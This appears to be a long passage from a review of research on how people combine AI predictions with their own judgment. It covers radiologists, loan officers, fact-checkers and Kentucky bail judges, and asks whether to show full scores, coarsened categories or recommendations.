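Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a condition as present if the average was above 0.5. The main analysis covers 41,920 assessments of two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality.

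The AI used only the X-ray but ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have ranked patients even more accurately. When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, they moved their own estimates about 18% of the way toward it.

The AI did not improve the radiologists' accuracy. Without the AI or the clinical history, their estimates were 0.226 away from the standard on average. The AI increased this error by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or about 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

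Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. When the AI predicted a probability below 0.2 that a condition was present, radiologists who saw the prediction became more accurate. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong treatment recommendations. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent. By the logic of Good's theorem, people who update correctly from correct beliefs should not get worse on average in any of these groups.

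### Which error the researchers infer

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with two errors. To estimate them, they use a formula for the radiologist's odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

odds after seeing the AI = (factor from the AI's prediction)^b × (own odds)^d

The factor is the number by which the prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who updates correctly has b and d equal to 1 and allows for what the AI's prediction and her own reading have in common. If b is less than d, she underweights the AI relative to her own reading, which is *automation neglect*. If b is greater than d, she shows *automation bias*. If she calculates the factor as though the AI's prediction were independent of her own reading, she shows *signal dependence neglect*, a general form of correlation neglect.

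The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 and included signal dependence neglect. So the radiologists seem to have given the AI too little weight and misjudged what its predictions added.

The second error can make a person update in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 0.40 because of a shadow on the X-ray. The AI predicts 0.30, which taken alone is evidence for the condition because it is twice the base rate. But the AI based its prediction on the same shadow, and a prediction of only 0.30 for such an image may be a reason to lower her estimate. If she overlooks this shared evidence, she raises her estimate instead, to 0.47 with the estimated weights. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, where correct updating would have lowered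 them.

Underweighting alone could not have caused the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if b is below 1, d equals 1 and the radiologist allows for the overlap, seeing the AI never makes her decisions worse on average, whatever she and the AI have seen. This is the earlier result that underreaction is safe, with the radiologist's own reading in place of the prior. Under signal dependence neglect, no values of b and d guarantee that safety.

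To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the assessments by how signal dependence neglect should affect them. Negative numbers mean the AI brought radiologists closer to the standard.

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Change with correct updating | Change if they only underweighted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 |
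| Could go either way | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| Hurts | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 |

Only the model with both errors produces an increase in the last row. Weighted by group size, correct updating would have cut the average error by about 0.077, or roughly a third. The model with both errors matches the signs of the changes better than their sizes, though. In the first row, it implies a change of only −0.018, about a fifth of the actual change.

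### What else could explain the results

Different aims are an unlikely cause, because the radiologists reported probabilities as well as recommendations. A doctor who fears missing a disease might treat at a low probability, but she has no need to misstate the probability. She might still misstate it to protect herself, by raising her estimate when the AI's is higher and never lowering it. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because radiologists revised downwards when the AI's prediction was close to zero. Lack of effort also seems unlikely, because radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

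A wrong idea of how the AI works is harder to rule out. A radiologist who updates perfectly but thinks the AI is less accurate than it is, or that it draws on different evidence, would produce similar data. The researchers take no position on this, although they had told participants that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples and tested their understanding. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. The distinction matters because explaining the tool better could correct a wrong idea about it but might do little for a habit of counting evidence twice.

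The evidence for underweighting is also weaker than the evidence for neglected overlap. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' unaided estimates to match how often the conditions were present, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own readings. The version with neglected overlap still fitted the data best.

Some results depend on the standard. When it is set by other participants who had seen the clinical history, rather than by the five specialists, the AI outperforms 43% of radiologists instead of 78%. Across the alternative standards, the AI's average effect on error ranges from −0.006 to +0.019. None of these estimates suggests a large average gain, and middling predictions do harm under most of the standards.

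The radiology formula may be wrong. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. In 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved most when the AI contradicted a confident view and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The formula implies relatively small moves when the first estimate is near 0 or 1. Two other rules predicted the average responses better. In one, people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief that fits the recommendation. In the other, they move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits it, and don't move if theirs already does.

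These were members of the public who saw only a recommendation, whereas the radiologists were experts who saw probabilities. In an earlier version of the radiology study, the preferred model had also outperformed 11 others. But a radiologist who moved partway towards the AI's number, with no view about overlap, would also do harm when she was rightly confident and the AI's prediction was middling. So the experiment is better evidence that radiologists combined the information badly than it is of how they did so.

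### Who gains, and who should decide

A different measure shows a small average gain. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 15 findings with AI predictions, counting only whether each radiologist's estimate was on the correct side of 0.5. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Most of these conditions are rare, so someone who never reported any of them would score above 90%. The gain may therefore come largely from fewer false alarms, which would fit the finding that the AI helps most when its prediction is close to zero.

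Martin also found that less accurate radiologists gained more, and that among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more. Both findings are correlations, but the second makes sense because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer.

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 for a radiologist's time. If radiologists updated correctly, the best system would often have them decide with the AI's help once a missed diagnosis was costly enough. Given how radiologists actually behave, the best system for airspace opacity involves them in at most 51% of cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction.

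## Full scores or simple categories: what to show a biased decision-maker

When people misread a prediction, a designer can hide it completely or take the less drastic step of merging the detailed scores into a few categories, which economists call *coarsening*. Lenders in the United States already work with categories such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer", which they get from the automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies.

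Two research teams give different advice on what to show people. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recommend a yes/no message with a carefully chosen cut-off. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in the August 2026 version of their paper on fact-checking, recommend automating the cases where the AI is confident and showing people the full score on the rest. Both teams assume that the designer and the decision-maker want the same outcome, so any merging of scores into categories is meant to correct for people misreading the evidence, not to get around different aims.

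### How merging scores can correct an officer

Suppose a bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so the bank and its loan officer both want to approve anyone with at least a 0.5 chance of repaying. An AI gives each applicant a score equal to their true chance of repaying, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Before seeing the score, the officer makes her own estimate from the application. Her estimate adds no information to the score, but she gives the two equal weight, so her final estimate is halfway between them.

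If the officer's impression of an applicant is 0.3, she approves only if the score is 0.7 or more. Someone who read the evidence correctly would approve from 0.5 upwards. Dreyfuss and Hoong call the range where their decisions differ, here 0.5 to 0.7, a *disagreement region*. Her decisions in this range lower her accuracy across all applicants with an impression of 0.3 from 75% to 71%.

Now suppose the tool tells her only whether the score is above 0.5. Applicants with a "yes" have an average score of 0.75, which brings her estimate to 0.525, so she approves them. Those with a "no" average 0.25, so she denies them. She now makes the same decisions as the ideal reader. Merging the scores works because the strongest applicants, whom she would have approved anyway, raise the average enough for her to approve the weaker applicants in the same group.

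The same message fails when her impression is 0.2. A "yes" then raises her estimate only to 0.475, so she denies everyone and is right 50% of the time, compared with 66% if she saw full scores. If the bank raised the cut-off to 0.6, a "yes" would mean an average score of 0.8, and she would approve those applicants and be right 74% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove, under mild assumptions about how she interprets merged scores, that if the designer knows the decision-maker's own impression of a case and she misreads the evidence, some yes/no cut-off leads to better decisions than the full score.

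The designer usually doesn't know the decision-maker's impression. In that case, Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the cut-off where someone with only the AI score would switch decisions, which is 0.5 in this example. Moving the cut-off changes the recommendation for applicants near it. It also changes who follows the recommendation, because a "yes" from a stricter tool is more persuasive. If a small move hardly affects who follows, and the cases in which people follow resemble the others, the designer can concentrate on giving the right recommendation and so use this cut-off.

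Even the best yes/no message can be worse than the full score. Suppose the officer's impressions vary from case to case and have no connection with the scores. With a yes/no message based on a cut-off of 0.5, she follows the tool when her impression is between 0.25 and 0.75 and follows her impression otherwise. If her impressions are spread evenly over that middle range, she is right 75% of the time with the message and 73% with full scores. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, she is right 62.5% of the time with the message and 66.7% with full scores, because a very high or very low score can change her mind in some cases where a plain "yes" or "no" cannot. Settling which is better requires data on real decision-makers.

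### An experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, with an average of 12 years in the field. The participants judged real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show whether each borrower repaid on time. They saw basic facts such as income, age, time in the current job and three credit scores, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI had the same facts and had been trained on data from about 300,000 past applicants.

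Each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order:

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists were right 4 percentage points more often with a yes/no message using a 50% cutoff than with the full probability, and 6 points more often than with no AI. Someone who simply followed the AI at that cutoff would have been right 82% of the time. The message closed about 40% of the gap between the specialists' unaided accuracy and 82%, and about a third of the gap between their accuracy with the full probability and 82%.

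Specialists who saw the full probability did 2 points better than those without AI, although a difference of this size could easily be chance. Showing the full probability was harmful only in comparison with showing less information from the AI.

Categories alone, with cut-offs at 30% and 70%, did not help either; specialists did about as well as they did with no AI. Correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus, so a specialist relying only on the AI score would switch decisions at 50%. A lender that loses more on a default than it gains on a good loan would need a higher cut-off.

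In most cases, the researchers also asked for the specialist's own estimate before showing the AI's output. Most specialists approved when their final estimate was above 50% and denied when it was below, which suggests that their mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs rather than a different threshold. They gave their own reading of the application too much weight. With the yes/no message set at a 50% cutoff, they tended to follow the AI when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90% and overrule it outside that range. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have turned down.

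The effect varied widely between people. Compared with no AI, the 50% message raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both groups did about equally well unaided. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist whichever of the three cut-offs suits them best would add another 2.5 points. About 45% of the specialists would get a cut-off other than 50%. This figure comes from a statistical model fitted to ten decisions per person and condition, so it needs a direct test. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) registers a trial with 200 to 300 loan staff to provide one.

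### Measuring accuracy at each score

Agarwal and colleagues measure a curve, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after the AI reports a probability of x. This lets them avoid modelling how people form beliefs. If people are right 62% of the time when the AI reports 0.5, then V(0.5) is 0.62, whether their errors come from overconfidence, carelessness or anything else.

The curve V shows whether merging scores would help. The loan officer whose impressions are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 correctly judges 54% of applicants who score 0.6 and 90% of those who score 0.9, an average of 72% if the groups are the same size. If the bank merges the groups and reports 0.75 for everyone, she approves them all and is right 75% of the time. Merging helps here because V(0.75) is above the straight line between V(0.6) and V(0.9).

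If V is convex, like the payoff curve behind Good's theorem, replacing several scores with their average can never raise accuracy, so the designer should show the full score in every case a human decides. Unlike that curve, V depends on what people actually do, not on what would be best for them, so it isn't always convex. It is always convex for a person who updates correctly and whose errors are independent of the AI's, but it may not be for someone who updates incorrectly.

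To decide which cases to automate, the designer can compare V(x) with the AI's accuracy when it acts on its own probability, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. Where V(x) is lower, the human makes the decision worse, and the designer should automate if the rules allow it.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the message conveys. Hearing "0.7" must have the same effect as hearing that the score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Neither the wording nor the designer's reasons for merging scores can matter. If this holds, the designer can measure V once, with full scores, and predict the result of any way of merging or automating without testing each one.

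### What happened with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on people judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, supplied the probabilities without internet access, while participants could search the web. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements after being shown the full AI probability.

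V, people's accuracy at each AI probability, was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. For example, people were right about 73% of the time when the AI probability was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81. If the designer merged equal numbers of statements from these two groups, people would see a probability of about 0.53 for all of them, and at that probability people were right only about 63% of the time.

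They also underused the AI's confident predictions. They would have done better by following the AI whenever its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values, they did better than the AI.

The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of several systems, and then tried them on 2,000 new participants:

| System | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
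| Humans decide everything with full scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Humans decide everything with three categories | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, humans decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, humans decide the rest with full scores | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the measurements. The 73.5% is the first-stage result, not a prediction. Full automation would have been right 73.3% of the time, so both the humans and the AI added something. But once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its score on the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its scores gave people little information.

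Automating the confident cases also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20 when people saw scores on the remaining cases, and to 16 when they didn't. The people who saw no scores knew only that 57% of the statements left to them were true. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) cites a related 2022 finding that people can perform better when they learn that an AI has deferred a case to them but don't see its prediction.

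Participants seem to have underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists discussed earlier showed the opposite pattern, discounting the AI more than they overrated themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Two experiments on such different tasks cannot establish this, but they suggest that people who underuse AI may need different training depending on why they do so.

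### The same system with a newer model

Because V describes the people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen with a better model. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, access to the web, ran it on 5,000 of the statements, and combined its probabilities with the V they had measured in 2024.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
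| Humans decide everything with full scores | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, humans decide the rest with full scores | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to humans in the last system | 45.5% | 13.9% |

A rule that humans must decide everything would do slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but more than 3 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best system still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but this improves its result by less than half a point because most of those statements lie near the edge of the range where humans do better.

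These estimates assume that people would respond to a score of 0.9 from the newer model exactly as they did to 0.9 from the older one. If they had learned to trust the newer model more, they might overrule it less, and the loss from letting them decide would shrink. The model's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements where its answer differed from the database's and found the database's answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

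### Why the two teams give different advice

An important difference between the experiments is whether the human knew anything the AI did not. In the loan experiment, the AI had every fact the specialists saw, and their estimates did not help predict repayment once the AI score was known. In the fact-checking experiment, people could look things up, and they were right 62% of the time on statements where the AI's score was 0.5.

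When people have nothing to add, getting them to make better decisions mostly means getting them to follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues tested this aim on their own data by replacing accuracy with the probability that participants agreed with the AI. The resulting curve was not convex, and the best message was a yes/no signal with a cut-off at about 0.52, much as Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend. Changing the goal reversed the advice, even though the participants and the AI were the same. This is good evidence that private information explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, although they also differed in other ways. For example, one used professionals and the other used members of the public.

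Real lenders may resemble the fact-checkers more than the participants in the loan experiment. A World Economic Forum article (2014) describes a comparison of loan officers with an algorithm that used only hard information, such as recorded facts about the borrower. Across about 32,000 borrowers, the average officer generated more annual profit than the algorithm, and the difference was three times the officer's pay. Today's models can use much more data, so the officers' advantage may have shrunk. But a bank should measure that advantage before adopting a message designed to make officers follow the AI.

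In the loan experiment, the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, well above the best result with a human. A bank that was free to automate and cared only about accuracy would therefore not need the yes/no message. Dreyfuss and Hoong instead treat the human decision as required and ask how to limit the resulting loss.

When a human has to decide, the two sets of results are closer than the advice suggests, because well-placed categories did not lower accuracy in either experiment. Fact-checkers did as well with three categories as with full scores, and the loan specialists did better with two. The researchers used V to choose the fact-checking cut-offs, 0.40 and 0.68, and showed participants the average probability in each category instead of a label.

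The two theories also make different assumptions. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a higher score always makes approval more likely, but they allow the human's information to overlap with the AI's. They point out that such overlap generally breaks the assumption behind V. Suppose a person sees exactly what the AI sees. If that information settles every case but the AI reports only the average probability, 0.5, she can still tell the true cases from the false ones. If the AI reports 0.5 because the information is useless, she can only guess. Her accuracy is 100% in the first situation and 50% in the second, although the reported probability is the same. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that overlap can make AI assistance harmful through correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as independent.

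Without AI assistance, the fact-checkers' judgments overlapped little with the AI's, with a correlation of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. They still did slightly better without AI than V predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. A hospital whose doctors and AI read the same scans should expect larger errors from this method and test the chosen system directly.

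Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they denied would have repaid, so they can't simply count correct decisions at each score. Dreyfuss and Hoong could count them only because they used past loans that Home Credit had approved, so their applicants may differ from the full range an officer sees.

### Is withholding detail manipulation?

A bank that merges scores into categories limits what an officer learns in order to change her decisions. She still signs each decision and may have to defend it. If she approves an applicant because she was shown a "yes", she might reasonably object on learning that the score was 0.51 and that the bank hid it because she would have rejected the applicant.

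Dreyfuss and Hoong answer that merging need not involve deception, because the bank announces the cut-off in advance and each message is true. Their participants knew the cut-off and how well the AI performed. Many also wanted less detail. When the specialists could choose, 69 asked for the full probability, 45 for a yes/no message and 35 for no AI. Those who chose the yes/no message were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus for it.

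This is a better defense against the charge of lying than against the charge of steering people, because a true message can still work by keeping someone from making a distinction she would have acted on. Asking for consent only partly addresses this, since people don't always choose what helps them. About half of the specialists who had done best with one of the yes/no messages still asked for the full probability, so a bank that respected their choice would give up some accuracy.

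The objection is stronger when the officer has private information. Suppose she knows that an applicant has just lost his job. That might be enough to reject someone with a score of 0.51 but not someone with a score of 0.99, and she can't distinguish the two from a plain "yes". When she has no private information, hiding the score removes nothing she could have used well. But her review then adds no knowledge about the applicant, and merging makes her more likely to approve whatever the tool recommends. An institution that values her review as an independent check has reason to object even if accuracy rises.

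Exaggerating scores is harder to defend, and it works less well once people notice. Because the fact-checkers underused the AI, a designer might overstate its confidence, for example by reporting every probability of 0.75 or more as 1. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, with humans deciding every case, accuracy would be 74.7% if people kept taking these numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved with unaltered scores, because they would have less information and the same bias.

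Merging can work even though the officer knows the rule, but its effect may weaken because applications that look weak to her will often have lower scores too. The officer with an impression of 0.3 approved after a "yes" because she took it to mean an average score of 0.75. If she instead reasons that a "yes" for an applicant who looks weak usually means a score of about 0.65, her estimate is only 0.475 and she denies the loan.

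Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, study how much this kind of reasoning matters. Their algorithm shows a few facts about a case instead of a score. A *naive* reader considers only the facts she sees, while a *sophisticated* reader also asks why the algorithm chose those facts and left out others. For example, if a tool for loan officers usually highlighted missed payments, a sophisticated officer would take it as good news when the tool highlighted none.

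Withholding facts can help even when everyone in the model wants the same outcome. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, readers did better with up to ten facts chosen for each home than with all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm has all the data on each case, so it can leave out a true fact that would mislead. For example, if a large house is unusually cheap, mentioning its size might push a buyer's estimate further from the real price.

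A selection designed for sophisticated readers can fail badly with naive ones, because it relies on readers to interpret what is missing. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. Under any selection rule, sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones, so the tool does not become less accurate if a user works out the rule. Guo and Spiess's guarantee assumes that the sophisticated reader knows the rule and updates correctly. An officer who has only begun to suspect that the bank is hiding something may not do both.

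## Blame, liability and effort: how tools change what decision-makers want

The loan officers in the last four sections had fixed aims. A tool could change what an officer believed about an applicant, but not how bad a default would be for her. Real tools often change both, which breaks the third premise of Good's theorem. An officer may fear blame for overruling a tool, and if the tool is usually right, she may see little point in doing her own checks.

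### A penalty for departing from advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models blame by assuming that the designer and the decision-maker agree about everything except the cost of going against the tool.

Suppose denying someone who would repay costs the bank 30 in lost profit, and approving someone who defaults also costs it 30. The officer weighs these losses as the bank does, so both have a threshold of 0.5. The bank then introduces a tool that recommends "approve" or "deny". If the officer approves an applicant despite a "deny" recommendation and the applicant defaults, she suffers an extra loss of 40, perhaps because she has to defend herself in an audit, while the bank still loses only 30.

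| Recommendation | Officer's loss if she approves a defaulter | Officer's loss if she denies someone who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| "Approve" | 30 | 30 |
| "Deny" | 70 | 30 |

After a "deny", she approves only if 30p is at least 70(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.7. In general, if G is the gain from a good loan, L the loss on a bad one and D the extra loss on a bad loan approved after a "deny", then a "deny" raises her threshold from L/(L + G) to (L + D)/(L + D + G).

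Her beliefs are still correct. She acts like the strict officer described earlier, but only towards applicants the tool has recommended denying. In this case the tool creates the disagreement interval from 0.5 to 0.7, which the strict officer already had when she started the job.

The model also allows an extra loss for wrongly denying someone after an "approve" recommendation. If that loss were 20, her threshold after an "approve" would fall to 30/80, or 0.375. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this loss to be smaller in many jobs, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

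The extra loss can also arise without an audit. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from prospect theory, a psychological model in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose the officer's reference point is what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation, and she gives losses twice the weight of gains. She then acts as if every mistake made against the advice caused a loss of 60 instead of 30. Her threshold is 2/3 after a "deny" and 1/3 after an "approve".

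Paperwork has a similar effect. If she has to fill in a form whenever she approves against a "deny", and she values the time and trouble at 12, her threshold is again 0.7. But if she valued them at more than 30, she would deny even an applicant she knew would repay, which blame for mistakes could not make her do.

### How a recommendation can be worse than none

Suppose half of all applicants would repay, the officer's interviews are right 80% of the time, and the tool's recommendations are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Without the tool, she follows her interviews and is right 80% of the time.

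Out of 100 applicants, the tool recommends denying 50, of whom 15 would repay. Nineteen of the 50 have a good interview, and 12 of those 19 (63%) would repay. The bank wants her to approve all 19, and she would do so without the penalty. With the penalty, her threshold is 70%, so she denies all 19. She is then right about 35 of the 50 applicants instead of 40.

After an "approve", she follows her interviews as before and judges 40 of the 50 cases correctly, so her overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If she faced no penalty, she would follow her interviews in every case and the tool would do no harm.

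The officer is also worse off. With a gain of 30 on each repaid loan and a loss of 30 on each default, her average payoff falls from 9 per application to 7.5. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because she can't ignore the tool without penalty, since she now loses 70 if she approves a loan despite a "deny" and the borrower defaults.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never helps the designer when the designer and the human otherwise have the same aims. They also prove that in some settings, every rule for issuing recommendations is worse than issuing none. This happens, for example, when the penalties in both directions are very high and the human knows much more than the tool.

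A penalty of this kind can make the officer and the tool together worse than the officer alone, but not worse than the tool alone. She departs from a recommendation only when she has a strong reason to, so on average her decisions are at least as good as the recommendations. In the example, her decisions are right 75% of the time and the recommendations 70%.

### Withholding recommendations

Suppose 10 of the 50 applicants with a "deny" have a 0.1 chance of repaying and the other 40 have a 0.35 chance. The bank could have the tool recommend denial for those 10 and give no recommendation for the other 90 applicants. The officer would deny the 10, correctly in 9 cases. She would follow her interviews for the other 90 and be right in 72 cases.

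| What the officer sees | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No tool | 80% |
| "Approve" or "deny" for everyone | 75% |
| The probability of repayment for everyone | 75% |
| "Deny" for the weakest 10, nothing for the rest | 81% |

The third row assumes that the officer treats any score below 0.5 as advice to deny, which McLaughlin and Spiess call an implicit recommendation. A good interview raises an applicant with a score of 0.35 only to 0.68, so she still denies him. A doctor may similarly read a high risk score as advice to order a test. Replacing recommendations with bare predictions may therefore change decisions very little.

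McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the tool can also give a neutral output that carries no penalty, some rule does at least as well as both the human alone and the tool alone. The no-penalty condition is important because if an auditor could look up the hidden 0.35 after a default, the officer might worry about applicants without a recommendation too.

The best recommendation can also differ from the decision the tool would make by itself. In one of their examples, a judge and an algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A released defendant commits a crime or misses court if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose wrongly releasing someone is three times as bad as wrongly jailing someone. If the algorithm had to decide alone, it should jail everyone for whom it sees a number above 0.25. But if a judge combines its advice with her own number,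 the advice is most useful when it switches from "release" to "jail" at 0.5. If she is also afraid to overrule a "jail" recommendation, the best cut-off is higher still, so that she gets that recommendation less often.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In these examples, penalizing the officer for departing from advice does harm because her aims were already right. If she is too cautious, a recommendation to approve may bring her decisions closer to what the designer wants. Evidence for this comes from Kentucky's bail system.

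After an arrest, a judge decides whether a defendant has to pay money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used one fixed checklist of twelve questions, reproduced in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a past conviction for felony escape added 3, and lacking a verified local address held for at least a year added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. A court employee described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

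A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14.

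Albright uses the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If recommendations matter only because they convey predictions, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, since judges could already learn the risk levels. But if recommendations also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

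Albright's model assumes that nobody blames a judge for a defendant's misconduct (a new crime or a missed court date) if she required money bail. Suppose half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and each one who does lowers the judge's utility by 10. Requiring money bail then lowers her utility by 5 on average. If criticism for misconduct after release without money bail lowers it by 40, she requires money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5/40, or 12.5%. If a recommendation shifts half of the blame to the legislature, the criticism lowers her utility by only 20, and she requires money bail only above 25%.

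Albright's model differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's in that following advice makes a mistake less bad for the decision-maker, rather than going against advice making it worse. Albright's version suits Kentucky better, because few people would ever learn that a judge had wrongly jailed someone.

### Comparing scores of 13 and 14

Defendants with 13 and 14 points have almost the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only the 13-point cases came with a recommendation. Albright estimates that, after that date, being on the moderate-risk side of this cut-off rather than the high-risk side raised a defendant's chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

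The recommendation explains only part of this difference. The judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both were already true before the law, when the gap at the cut-off was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, and this makes the recommendation's effect harder to isolate. To estimate how often judges already used the risk levels, Albright looks at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation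 to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Among defendants with 14 points, 16% avoided money bail. The recommendation therefore made lenient decisions about 30–40% more common for cases near the cut-off. McKay reports 50%, from an earlier version of the study. In the latest version, 50% is the rise for all low-risk and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones. That is a rise of about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%. Albright treats the 50% figure as an upper bound because it includes the effect of making judges consider the risk levels.

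The range of 30–40% looks more precise than it is, because it reflects uncertainty about how much hearing "moderate" instead of "high" sways judges but not the chance variation in the estimates. The data also cover less than three months before the law. A second test supports the main finding, though. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, so learning the risk level should have made little difference. Their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

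So the recommendation changed decisions without changing the predictions. Showing that it did so by reducing blame is harder, because Albright did not measure blame, and judges may just have thought they should do what the legislature asked. The evidence for the role of blame is mostly anecdotal. In New York, for example, judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after his office requested low bail for a man who then killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

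### Who gained in Kentucky

Money bail can seriously harm a defendant. McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 whose judge set bail at $7,500. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A recommendation that makes judges less willing to demand money can therefore help defendants, through the same mechanism that hurt good loan applicants in the earlier example.

Releases rose less than the change in bail decisions might suggest, because many defendants can pay bail and others can stay in jail for other reasons. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Defendants may also not have benefited equally, since Albright found in earlier work that judges departed from lenient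 recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Albright's estimates also don't show whether the recommendation improved social welfare, because they measure bail decisions, not the crimes or missed court dates that may have followed. Whether someone sees the change as an improvement depends on whether they think judges had been too cautious.

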